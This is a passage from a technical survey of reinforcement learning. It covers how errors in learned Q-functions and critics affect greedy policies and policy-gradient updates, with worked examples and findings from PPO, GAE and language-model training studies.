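V*(s) = Q*(s,a*) ≤ Q̂(s,a*) + β/(1−γ) ≤ Q̂(s,â) + β/(1−γ) ≤ Q^π̂(s,â) + 2β/(1−γ).

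Since Q^π̂(s,â) = V^π̂(s), the performance loss is at most 2β/(1−γ), which is 200β at γ = 0.99. Singh and Yee refer to Williams and Baird for tighter bounds based on the Bellman error. *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (Williams and Baird, 1994) is devoted to the subject.

The table compares the two bounds for four pairs of estimates in the one-state example.

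| Estimates (good, bad) | Value error ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | Bellman error β | 2β/(1−γ) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.51, 99.49 | 0.49 | 98 | 0.975 | 195 | 0 |
| 99.49, 99.51 | 0.51 | 102 | 0.995 | 199 | 100 |
| 49.99, 50.01 | 50.01 | 10,002 | 0.52 | 104 | 100 |
| 60, 59 | 40 | 8,000 | 0.4 | 80 | 0 |

Either bound can be the smaller, so a tester who can compute both should use the lower one. The value-error bound is far too large in the last two rows because most of the error there is an offset shared by both actions. The third row nearly attains the Bellman-error bound, so the factor 2/(1−γ) can't be improved in general.

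The direct argument also tightens the guarantee of Zitovsky and colleagues. With the same 50 evenly covered state-action pairs and root mean square Bellman error of 0.001 as before, the worst-case Bellman error is at most 0.001 × √50 ≈ 0.007, so at γ = 0.99 the bound on the loss falls from 1,000 to 1.4. This works only because the data cover every pair, which is infeasible in a large problem. Conveniently, though, the bound depends only on the final Q̂, however many errors accumulated in the updates that produced it.

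### When the worst case is too pessimistic

A policy loses 2ε/(1−γ) only if it makes a mistake that loses 2ε at every step, which requires it to stay in states where such mistakes are possible. In real problems, at least one of these conditions often doesn't hold.

The cake example of Bellemare and colleagues fails the last check. An estimation error as large as the tiny gap is enough to make the agent eat whenever it can. At γ = 0.99 the bound on the loss is 200 times the error, but the actual loss is only 1.98 times the error, because the agent can't keep eating for long.

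Li's (2022) seminar slides, *Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-state example in which the loss does grow with the effective horizon. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of ε per step or move to the second, where the reward is 2ε per step. If it overestimates the value of the first state by ε and underestimates the second by ε, it stays in the first state forever and loses ε/(1−γ). Li points out that the gap in this example shrinks along with ε. In an application the gap is fixed, and the loss is zero once the error falls below half the gap.

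Farahmand turned this observation into a theorem in 2011 for problems with two actions, where the gap in state s is |Q*(s,1) − Q*(s,2)|. The theorem assumes that small gaps are rare. Specifically, there are constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0, the probability of a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ when states are drawn from the optimal policy's long-run distribution. Exact ties don't count, since either action is then optimal. A larger ζ (zeta) means that near-ties are rarer, and the condition always holds when ζ = 0 and c = 1.

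The proof combines the half-gap rule with the performance difference lemma. A greedy decision can cost something only where the gap is between 0 and 2ε, and such states have probability at most c(2ε)^ζ. The cost there is at most 2ε, so the average cost of one decision is at most c(2ε)^(1+ζ). Adding up the decisions over time gives

performance loss ≤ C·c·(2ε)^(1+ζ),

where C is Farahmand's version of the concentrability coefficient, which is at least 1/(1−γ).

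For ε = 0.05 and c = 1, the bound on the average value lost per decision is 0.1 if ζ = 0, 0.01 if ζ = 1 and 0.001 if ζ = 2. Halving the error halves the bound if ζ = 0 and quarters it if ζ = 1. Reducing the error helps less when it is averaged over states. With root mean square error, the bound is proportional to the error raised to the power 2(1+ζ)/(2+ζ), which is 4/3 at ζ = 1. With mean absolute error, the power is 1 for every ζ.

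In Farahmand's 500-state chain walk, the loss shrank roughly as the 1.85th power of the worst-case error, so ζ was about 0.85. The measured gap distribution does have very little probability near zero. At the experiment's γ of 0.95, it takes 90 sweeps to cut the error a hundredfold and 49 to cut the loss by the same factor.

Farahmand left problems with more than two actions to future work. For worst-case error, the argument carries over if g is the difference in value between the best action and the best suboptimal one, because a mistaken choice still loses at least g and at most 2ε in value. The more serious limitation is that ζ and c describe Q*, so a practitioner can't know them before solving the problem. The theorem explains why a policy can be nearly optimal long before its Q-function is accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular policy is nearly optimal.

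The worst case is realistic when the agent acts at short intervals. Splitting each step of the one-state example into ten, as before, reduces the tolerable error from 0.5 to 0.05, but a policy that always picks the bad action still loses nearly 100.

### Widening the gap

Another remedy is to change what the learner estimates so that bad actions get lower values. Bellemare and colleagues propose several update rules that do this. Their consistent Bellman operator changes the target only when an action leads back to the same state, in which case the target uses the value of repeating that action instead of the value of the best action. In the one-state example, the good action still has a value of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the bad one now has a value of 0, because its value is computed as if the agent kept choosing it. The gap grows from 1 to 100, so errors just below 50 no longer change the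 greedy action.

Large problems rarely return to exactly the same state, so for neural networks the paper uses a version of advantage learning, a method devised by Leemon Baird. If y(s,a) is the usual target, the new one is

y(s,a) − α[max over b of Q̂(s,b) − Q̂(s,a)],

with α between 0 and 1. The rule subtracts a fraction of the current estimated gap at every update. When learning has settled, each action's distance from the best is 1/(1−α) times its true distance, so α = 0.9 makes every gap ten times as wide. The researchers prove that rules of this kind leave the value of the best action at V* and keep suboptimal actions below it, as long as the learner can represent the Q-function exactly.

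A wider gap helps only if the errors grow by less than the gap does. In the one-state example, suppose that every update recomputes both estimates and adds fresh, normally distributed errors, whose difference has a standard deviation of 1. With the usual target, the difference between the estimates has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so its sign is wrong 16% of the time. Advantage learning with α = 0.9 keeps 90% of the previous difference at each update, so the errors partly average out. The mean is then 10 and the standard deviation 2.3, and the sign is wrong less than once in 100,000 updates. If the error is instead systematic, and every update shifts the difference by 1.5 towards the bad action, the usual target gives a difference of −0.5 and advantage learning gives −5. The agent picks the bad action in both cases, but the gap in that action's favour is ten times as wide with advantage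 learning, which makes the mistake look more certain.

The rules helped in experiments. On the simulated bicycle, the consistent operator produced policies that balanced and reached the goal after fewer sweeps, while the usual operator at first produced policies that circled the goal forever. On 60 Atari games, after 100 million training frames, advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 games and worse on one. In a setting with 200 million frames, the median improvement was 8.4% and the mean 27%, so a minority of games accounts for much of the gain. In an episode of Space Invaders, the rules produced much larger action gaps than DQN, but also lower and more realistic value estimates. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that wider gaps reduce the overestimation caused by taking a maximum, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the benefit came from better ranking alone.

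### Greedy actions that change with every update

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single update to a neural network changes the greedy action. The researchers compared the network before and after the update on states from the agent's memory of past play, across 15 Atari games. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN, a variant of DQN, even though each update used only 32 transitions. It changed in about 6% of states for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

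The researchers conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a function approximator in which every update affects every state. Replacing the deep network with a linear function reduced churn dramatically, and so did advantage learning. Churn was also lower when the gaps were larger. Several other plausible causes did not matter much, since churn continued when the researchers fixed the data, replaced bootstrapped targets with observed returns, or gave the agent redundant actions.

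In those 9% of states, one update must have changed the difference between two estimates by more than the estimated gap. So a small estimated gap in such a network is weak evidence that the greedy action is better. Whether the changes do harm depends on the true gaps. On Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal. This suggests that the changes were mostly between actions of nearly equal value. In the one-state example, by contrast, picking the bad action in 5% of steps would lose 5 points out of 100.

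Churn also helps agents explore. Double DQN learned well on many games without any random actions, because its greedy policy kept changing by itself. When Schaul and colleagues also made it act with a copy of the network that they refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Suppressing churn during training can therefore hurt learning, but a system in use doesn't need churn. A test of one saved network applies only to that network, since the next update may produce a noticeably different policy.

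*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) addresses a related problem, how much policies from separate training runs differ. It uses a Boltzmann policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂(s,a)/T), where a higher temperature T spreads the choices more evenly. If two runs produce Q-functions that differ by at most Δ in a state, and T is at least Δ/κ, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in that state, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most 2κ. Greedy policies have no such bound, because an arbitrarily small difference in Q-values can change which action is chosen.

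In the one-state example, one run estimates 99.49 for the good action and 99.51 for the bad one, and another run estimates the reverse. Their greedy policies lose 100 and 0. With κ = 0.1, the temperature is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so the two softer policies pick the good action 47.5% and 52.5% of the time and lose 52.5 and 47.5. The average loss is 50 for both the greedy and the softer policies, so softening makes the runs more consistent but no more accurate.

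A single run has no access to the others, so Hussing and colleagues train two critics on the same data and set the temperature from their disagreement. On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude and roughly halved the variance of returns. The method maintained performance but needed somewhat more data.

### A test, state by state

The half-gap rule also works with the estimated gap ĝ, the difference between the two highest values of Q̂ in a state. If every error in that state is below ĝ/2, the greedy action is the best one, by the earlier argument with Q̂ and Q* swapped. This version is usable because ĝ is known, but it still requires a bound on the errors, since errors alone can produce a gap. If two actions have equal true values and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gap averages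 1.13.

Reference values for Q* are seldom available, but a tester with a simulator can use the Q-function of the greedy policy π̂ instead. The tester freezes Q̂, samples states, and in each one simulates the greedy action, the runner-up and a few others, following π̂ afterwards. If another action does better than the greedy one, the greedy choice was a mistake. If no action did better in any state, V^π̂ would satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and π̂ would be optimal. Otherwise, if A is the largest advantage of any action over the greedy one in any state, the performance difference lemma limits the loss relative to the optimal policy to at most A/(1−γ).

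The table shows what such a test might find in four states, with two actions in each.

| State | Q̂ (greedy, runner-up) | Estimated gap | Reference values | Largest error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0, 47.0 | 5.0 | 51.0, 48.5 | 1.5 | Right, and the error is below half the gap |
| 2 | 40.0, 39.8 | 0.2 | 34.0, 33.7 | 6.1 | Right, because the errors are nearly equal |
| 3 | 61.0, 60.5 | 0.5 | 60.0, 60.4 | 1.0 | Wrong, at a cost of 0.4 |
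| 4 | 30.0, 24.0 | 6.0 | 22.0, 25.0 | 8.0 | Wrong, at a cost of 3.0 |

State 4 deserves attention first because its estimated gap is the largest in the table, so neither a softer policy nor averaging recent networks is likely to correct the choice. The overestimate of 8 suggests that the training data lack the greedy action in that state. State 3 is a near-tie, so choosing the wrong action there loses little value. The average loss in value from the greedy action over the four states is 0.85. If a corrected policy visited them equally often, the lemma gives a gain of 0.85/(1−γ), or 85 at γ = 0.99.

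Noise in the reference values can make a correct greedy action look wrong. If each action's value is averaged over n simulated returns with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a difference of d between two actions' values at two standard errors, the tester needs n = 8σ²/d² returns per action, which is 200 for σ = 5 and d = 1.

The sampled states should include some that the greedy policy does not reach. Suppose a reward lies behind two doors in a row and the policy opens neither. Opening only the first gains nothing, because the policy then turns back at the second, so a test at the first door finds no mistake. To find it, the tester has to test the state between the doors.

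Without a simulator, the tester can compare ĝ with how much two critics disagree about the same pair of actions, or count how often the greedy action changes between successive saved networks. A state where the critics rank the actions differently, or where the greedy action keeps changing, needs more data or a fallback rule. Agreement between the critics is weaker evidence, because critics trained on the same data can share an error like the one in state 4.

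## Estimating a policy gradient with a learned critic

A greedy policy can switch from the best action to the worst when one estimate changes slightly. An actor changes its action probabilities only a little at each update, so an inaccurate critic harms the policy gradually, through many small updates in the wrong direction. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) gives this smoothness as a reason for learning a policy directly, and proves the theorem behind actor-critic methods.

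### The policy gradient theorem

The theorem applies to a policy that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with its parameters θ. (With continuous actions, a method can instead follow the slope of Q̂ with respect to the action, which requires a different kind of accuracy.) The proof starts from V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a). Differentiating with respect to θ gives

∇V^π(s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s,a) + Σ π(a|s) ∇Q^π(s,a).

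The reward does not depend on θ, so the Bellman equation gives ∇Q^π(s,a) = γE[∇V^π(s′)]. The last sum is therefore the quantity on the left, one step later and discounted. Substituting the formula into itself along the policy's path leaves

∇J(π) = Σ_t γ^t E[Σ_a ∇π(a|s_t) Q^π(s_t,a)].

Since ∇π = π∇log π, the inner sum is an average over the policy's own actions. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives the form used earlier:

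∇J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[Q^π(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)].

Changing θ also changes which states the policy visits, but the policy gradient formula contains no derivative of the state distribution. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own experience if it has a substitute for Q^π.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Replacing Q^π with Q̂ adds a bias of 1/(1−γ) × E[(Q̂ − Q^π)∇log π]. Subtracting any function b(s) that ignores the action from the error leaves the bias unchanged, just as subtracting V^π(s) from Q^π leaves the gradient unchanged. The length of the bias therefore satisfies

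|bias| ≤ 1/(1−γ) × E[|Q̂(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) − b(s)| × |∇log π(a|s)|].

The bound holds for every b, so a tester can use whichever b makes it smallest. If b(s) is the critic's error in state s, averaged over the policy's actions, the first factor is the error in the estimated advantage.

In the one-state example, when the policy picks each action with probability 0.5, ∇log π is +0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one. The gradient is then 25 times the critic's value for the good action minus its value for the bad one, with the subtraction done first.

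| Critic values (good, bad) | Errors | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5, 49.5 | 0, 0 | 25 |
| 80.5, 79.5 | +30, +30 | 25 |
| 55, 45 | +4.5, −4.5 | 250 |
| 49.9, 50.1 | −0.6, +0.6 | −5 |

The largest errors in the table, those of 30, are harmless because choosing b = 30 makes the bound zero. The smallest non-zero errors, those of 0.6, reverse the direction of learning. Their bound with b = 0 is 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30, exactly the distance from 25 to −5.

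The gradient has the right sign whenever both errors are below 0.5, the same tolerance as for the greedy choice. Exceeding that tolerance does less immediate harm here, though. With a step size of 0.01, the gradient of −5 lowers the probability of the good action from 50% to 48.75% and the policy's value from 50 to 48.75, whereas switching to the greedy policy would reduce the value to zero at once. If the critic makes the same errors about every later policy, each update lowers the probability further and the value still drifts towards zero.

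A small enough step along the estimated gradient improves the policy if the estimate is within 90 degrees of the true gradient. This is guaranteed when the bias, the difference between the estimated and true gradients, is shorter than the true gradient. That condition becomes harder to meet as the policy approaches a local optimum, because the true gradient shrinks. Learning stops when the estimated gradient is zero, and at that point the true gradient is as long as the bias.

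The bias depends on how often the policy visits each state-action pair, unlike the worst-case bounds for greedy policies. *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) calculates it exactly for a policy with one parameter per state-action pair. The error in each component of the gradient is the error in the estimated advantage, times the share of time that the policy spends on that pair, times 1/(1−γ). With equal action probabilities, an advantage error of 10 in a state that takes up 1% of the policy's time therefore causes the same gradient error as an advantage error of 0.1 in a state that takes up all of it. The formula has no concentrability coefficient as long as the states and actions come from the current policy.

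### A critic with large errors and an exact gradient

Sutton and colleagues found that a critic gives the exact policy gradient, even without matching Q^π, if it meets two conditions. First, it is compatible with the policy, meaning that its derivative with respect to its weights w equals ∇log π(a|s). Second, it is a least-squares fit to Q^π on the states and actions that the policy visits.

The simplest compatible critic is Q̂(s,a) = w·∇log π(a|s). At the best fit, the error Q^π − Q̂ times the critic's derivative with respect to w averages to zero. That derivative is ∇log π, so this average is the bias in the policy gradient, which is therefore zero.

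In the one-state example, the compatible critic has a single weight w and gives 0.5w for the good action and −0.5w for the bad one. The squared error against the true values, 50.5 and 49.5, is smallest at w = 1, where the critic gives 0.5 and −0.5. Both values are 50 too low, but the gradient is still 25 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 25.

Those two values happen to be the correct advantages, but a compatible critic can get the advantages wrong and still give the correct gradient. Suppose that a state has three actions with true advantages of 2, −3 and 1, and that the policy's only parameter moves probability from the third action to the first. At equal probabilities, ∇log π is 1, 0 and −1. The best fit is w = 0.5, which gives values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The critic ranks the third action below the second, although the third is really better by 4. The estimated and true gradients still agree, because the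 critic is wrong only about changes that this policy cannot make. The average of advantage times ∇log π is 1/3 in both cases.

Sutton and colleagues also prove that a policy trained with such a critic converges to a point where the gradient is zero, if the step sizes shrink suitably and the critic reaches its best fit after every policy update. Practical systems rarely meet these conditions. The critic needs one weight for each policy parameter, and its features change with every policy update. Its values average to zero in each state, so it approximates the advantage and cannot supply the state values needed for bootstrapping.

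### Bias and noise

An agent estimates the gradient from a finite batch of actions, so its estimate contains sampling noise as well as bias. More samples reduce the noise but leave the bias unchanged.

With the exact Q-values as weights, the two possible samples in the one-state example are 25.25 and −24.75, as before. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 25, so it takes 10,000 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean. The critic's shared error of 30 cancels in expectation, so the mean is the same, but it raises the standard deviation to 40 and the number of samples needed to 25,600, which can slow learning.

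Subtracting the policy's average critic value makes every sample 0.25 in both cases, which removes the noise. With the critic whose errors are −0.6 and +0.6, it makes every sample −0.05, so different batches would agree perfectly on the wrong direction. Agreement between batches is therefore no evidence that the critic is accurate. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider bias more dangerous than variance because it can lead to a policy that is not even a local optimum, however much data the agent collects.

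### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues propose a way to trade one kind of error for the other. Their critic learns only V̂, which has fewer inputs than Q̂ and is therefore easier to learn. The TD error δ_t that advantage actor-critic uses relies on the critic's value for the very next state, V̂(s_{t+1}). Adding the next TD error, discounted, replaces V̂(s_{t+1}) with one more observed reward and the value of the state after it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average over all such lengths, which simplifies to

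Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …,

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is the TD error alone. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and leave the observed discounted return minus V̂(s_t).

At λ = 1, the critic enters only through V̂(s_t), which doesn't depend on the action, so its errors add noise but no bias. At lower λ, its errors about later states can add bias. The one-state example can't show this because both actions lead to the same place. Suppose instead that a policy goes to a left or right room with equal probability. Neither move gives a reward, but the next step gives a reward of 1 in the left room and 0 in the right room, and the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, going left is better by 0.99. The critic wrongly values the left room at 0.2 and the right room at 0.6.

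| λ | Expected advantage of left minus that of right |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

The critic's value for the starting state doesn't affect any row. At λ = 0 the agent learns to go right, and from about λ = 0.29 upwards it learns to go left.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, derive the expected error of GAE for any critic. Write e(s) = V̂(s) − V^π(s). If the critic is right about the value at the end of an episode, the expected error for an action taken in state s_t is

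−e(s_t) + γ(1−λ) × E[e(s_{t+1}) + γλ e(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)² e(s_{t+3}) + …].

The term −e(s_t) cancels in the gradient. The other terms can differ between actions because different actions lead to different states. In a long episode, their weights add up to γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ).

The table gives these weights for γ = 0.99. Its last column shows the standard deviation of GAE with an exact critic, relative to λ = 0, if every TD error has the same variance.

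| λ | Weight on the error in the next state | Total weight on errors in later states | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.95 almost removes the effect of an error confined to the next state, but does little about an error that persists across many states. If an action leads into a region that the critic overvalues by 10, and the agent stays there for hundreds of steps, the estimated advantage of that action is still about 8.3 too high.

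Even λ = 1 leaves some bias if the data stop before the episode does, because the agent must then use V̂ to estimate the remaining return. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Wang and Cui, 2026) gives the average weight of that final estimate over a segment of T steps as γ(1−γ^T)/((1−γ)T). At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.05 for a segment of 2,048 steps. If 16 parallel simulators collect the same amount of data, each segment has 128 steps and the weight is 0.56.

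Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before training the critic on the current batch. If the critic trained first and fitted the batch so closely that every TD error was zero, the estimated gradient would also be zero.

In their experiments, intermediate values of λ worked best. When balancing a pole on a cart, the policy improved fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, the best values were between 0.96 and 0.99. With λ = 0, the bias was excessive and performance was poor. When the robot had to stand up from lying on its back, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. These results suggest starting with λ around 0.95, but a more accurate critic allows a lower λ.

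### How well critics fit in simulated robot control

These methods are usually tested on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the critics of trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), two algorithms that try to limit how far each update moves the policy. The critics fitted their training targets well, even on new data, but they were off by about 50% on average when compared with the returns the policies actually obtained.

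Both can be true because of how the targets were computed. Each target was the previous critic's estimate plus the GAE advantage, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. By the formula above, such a target keeps 83% of any offset that the previous critic had equally at all states, so even a critic that fits its targets perfectly removes only 17% of the offset per round. Meanwhile, the true value keeps changing as the policy changes.

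Ilyas and colleagues then measured how much the critics reduced noise in the gradient estimates. For each policy, they estimated the gradient repeatedly from separate batches and compared the directions. A near-exact value function, fitted to five million state-action pairs from the same policy, made the estimates agree much better than the learned critic did. The learned critic improved agreement over using no critic, but the difference looked small at the usual batch size of about 2,000. Even so, agents trained without a critic collected almost ten times less reward.

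At that batch size, the estimated gradients correlated poorly with a reference gradient computed from ten million pairs. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative and worsened as training went on, but the agents kept improving. The reference came from the same formula with more data, so this comparison measures sampling noise but not the critic's bias. The study therefore shows that the critics were inaccurate as value functions, but not how much their errors changed the gradient's direction.

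Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) later tested how changing the critic's training affects the policy, in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*. PPO trains its critic far more than the basic policy gradient method does. With their default settings, PPO makes ten passes over each batch of 2,048 steps in groups of 64, or 320 updates of both networks. The basic method updates each network once per batch. They kept the basic method's single policy update and increased only the number of critic updates.

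The basic method improved steadily with more critic updates per batch and levelled off at about 50 updates. With that many, it matched PPO on three robots (the half-cheetah, hopper and walker) and beat it on the more complex ant and humanoid. The error in the critic's estimate for the starting state also shrank until it fluctuated around zero.

Wang and colleagues also compared λ = 0.95 with λ = 1, using 100 critic updates for the basic method. The table gives the mean reward over five runs.

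| Method | λ | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 100 critic updates | 0.95 | 2,602 | 3,458 | 4,929 |
| Basic, 100 critic updates | 1 | 2,323 | 3,124 | 4,381 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 1,965 | 2,528 | 4,489 |
| PPO | 1 | 1,611 | 1,432 | 2,604 |

Moving to λ = 1 lowered the basic method's score by about 10% on each robot, and PPO's by 18%, 43% and 42%. This would be expected if a well-fitted critic removed more of the extra noise. But PPO also makes 320 policy updates with the same noisy advantages, which could explain the difference equally well. Scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2,700 for PPO on the half-cheetah at λ = 0.95.

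Wang and colleagues conclude that accurate value estimation matters more than limiting the size of policy updates. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that too little critic training limited the basic method's performance. The comparison with PPO is less clear, partly because the basic method used a higher learning rate on four of the five robots. PPO's results on the ant and the humanoid also improved greatly when it made two passes over each batch in groups of 512, which cut the number of critic updates from 320 to eight. That cut would have hurt if critic training were all that mattered. They attribute the improvement to less aggressive policy updates.

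Their error measure is also lenient. It is the signed difference between return and estimate, so errors of opposite sign can cancel, and it is taken only in the starting state, with the policy's randomness switched off. Ilyas and colleagues averaged the sizes of the errors over many states. A critic could do well on the newer measure and still be 50% off on the older one, and neither measure compares actions within a state.

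Wang and colleagues list the default number of critic updates per batch for TRPO in four software libraries, and it ranges from 5 to 80. Someone whose policy isn't improving can raise that number without collecting more data. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to continuous control and do not extend them to language models.

### Convergence with a learned critic

Schulman and colleagues left open how error in the value function leads to error in the policy gradient. Several analyses from 2026 examine how critic error affects the actor, under simplifying assumptions.

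Labbi and colleagues study small problems in which the policy and the critic are stored as tables and the agent receives a bonus for acting randomly. With an exact critic, the variance of a one-sample gradient estimate is at most a constant times the squared length of the true gradient, so the noise vanishes as the policy approaches the optimum. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimal value then grows as log(1/ε). With a learned critic, it grows roughly as 1/ε. Reaching ε = 0.001 therefore takes about 1.5 times as many samples as reaching ε = 0.01 with the exact critic, and about ten times as many with the learned one.

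The method updates the critic H times before each actor update. The critic's error comes from what remains of its initial error, the change in the true Q-function caused by the last actor update, and the noise in the critic's own updates. More critic updates shrink only the leftover initial error, and H needs to grow only as log(1/ε). After that, reducing the error further requires smaller steps.

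The experiments used H = 8, 16, 32 and 64 on grids of up to 16 squares and on random problems with up to 16 states. Over 5,000 actor updates, a larger H always gave faster learning and a better final policy, and the exact critic did best. But the runs were compared at equal numbers of actor updates, so those with H = 64 used eight times as many critic samples as those with H = 8.

The theorem can't be used to choose H in practice because its constants depend on a lower bound on the probability of any action. For the smallest random problem, with γ = 0.99, four states and a bonus weight of 0.05, the formula gives a bound below e^(−13,000,000). The theorem shows how the resources needed grow with the required accuracy, but its constants are far too large to predict what a real run would need.

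Su and colleagues analyse a version of PPO that is closer to practice, in which actor and critic learn together from the same batch and reuse it several times. The critic's error biases the actor's update, and the actor's update makes the critic out of date. The strength of this feedback is a number ρ, proportional to

[γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ)]² × (actor step size / critic step size)²

in long episodes. If ρ is below 1, the analysis bounds both the average squared gradient and the critic's average error, and the feedback enlarges the bounds by a factor of 1/(1−ρ). At γ = 0.99, raising λ from 0 to 0.95 lowers ρ by 29%, and raising it to 0.99 lowers it by 75%. Halving the actor's step size also lowers it by 75%. At λ = 1 there is no feedback, but errors from reusing the batch and from PPO's limits on policy changes remain.

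With suitably decreasing step sizes, both errors shrink as T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates, so reducing them tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates. The analysis assumes that the critic can represent V^π exactly and learns from complete observed returns, whereas the critics that Ilyas and colleagues examined learned from bootstrapped targets. Training need not diverge when ρ is above 1, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

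Dong and colleagues analyse learning from one unbroken stream of experience and find an error that a perfect critic would not remove. In the policy gradient theorem, later states get less weight, but most implementations weight every step equally and therefore average the gradient over a slightly different mixture of states. The bound on the final error includes a term for this mismatch that doesn't shrink with more training, so the policy can stop short of a local optimum.

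### Testing a critic's effect on the gradient

A tester can check the gradient for bias without reference values for Q^π, because λ = 1 removes the critic's bias when episodes run to their end. The tester freezes the actor and the critic, collects a large set of complete episodes and splits it into halves A and B. The tester then computes one gradient from A with the λ used in training, one from A with λ = 1 and one from B with λ = 1, and measures the cosine similarity between each gradient from A and the gradient from B.

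If the critic adds no bias, the gradient with the lower λ should agree with B at least as well as the gradient with the higher λ, because it normally contains less noise. If it agrees clearly less well, the critic's errors are changing the gradient's direction. If both cosines are near zero, the sample is too small to show anything. The batches of 2,000 steps that Ilyas and colleagues examined would often be too small, so this test may need many times the data of a normal update. The test is worth repeating late in training, when the true gradient is smaller and the same critic error changes its direction more.

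When the test finds a bias, raising λ reduces it immediately but adds noise, which calls for larger batches. Training the critic for more updates per batch requires only more computation, and it helps if the critic is lagging behind the policy. If the critic's inputs or size prevent it from distinguishing the states that different actions lead to, its error will persist however long it trains, and a higher λ is the safer choice.

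## Testing the critic when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use actor-critic methods to train language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A tester can restart a language model from any point in its text, so reference values are easier to obtain than in most settings. Several research groups have used these values to test critics directly.

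### Text as the state, a token as the action

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the action determines it with certainty. The reward usually comes only at the end and is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. γ is normally 1, so V^π(s) is the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from s.

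For every token before the last, the Bellman equation then reduces to

Q^π(s,a) = V^π(s′),

where s′ is the text s with the token a added. The advantage of a token is V^π(s′) − V^π(s), the change it makes to the probability of success. A critic that gives values to partial answers is therefore also a Q-function for tokens. Most tokens change the value very little, but a few change it a lot. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show an answer in which the probability of success fell by 0.992 when the model wrongly wrote that x = 0 was the only solution.

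PPO's critic is usually a copy of the language model that outputs one number at each position instead of predicting a token. With λ = 1, its training target at every position is the final reward R, and GAE gives token t the weight R − V̂(s_t). Values of λ that work in robot control are too low here. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away is scaled down to 0.6% of its value, so the advantage estimate depends almost entirely on the critic.

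Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If three of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.375, so every token in a correct answer gets a weight of 0.625 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.375. (GRPO also divides these weights by the group's standard deviation.) A variant called RLOO leaves each answer out of its own average. This multiplies every weight by 8/7, giving 0.714 and −0.429.

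GRPO uses the group average as an estimate of the prompt's value and applies it to every token in the answer. A critic can improve on this only by giving different values to different positions within an answer. At λ = 1, the weights of two neighbouring tokens differ by exactly V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t), so a critic that gives every position the same value does no more than GRPO.

### Three tests against sampled continuations

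The oldest of the three is the 256-continuation test in *VinePPO* (2024). *VinePPO* applied it at each reasoning step to models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on school and competition mathematics. For the larger model on competition problems, the share of critic values within 0.05 of the reference rose to 65% during training. Even an exact critic would fall outside that margin some of the time, as calculated in an earlier section.

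They also tested whether the critic could rank next steps. From one partial answer, they sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing would, one time in five. Some of these choices were probably near-ties, because many steps hardly change the probability of success. But the paper's proposed method, which estimates each step's value from a few continuations, picked the best step much more reliably, so many of the differences were large enough to detect.

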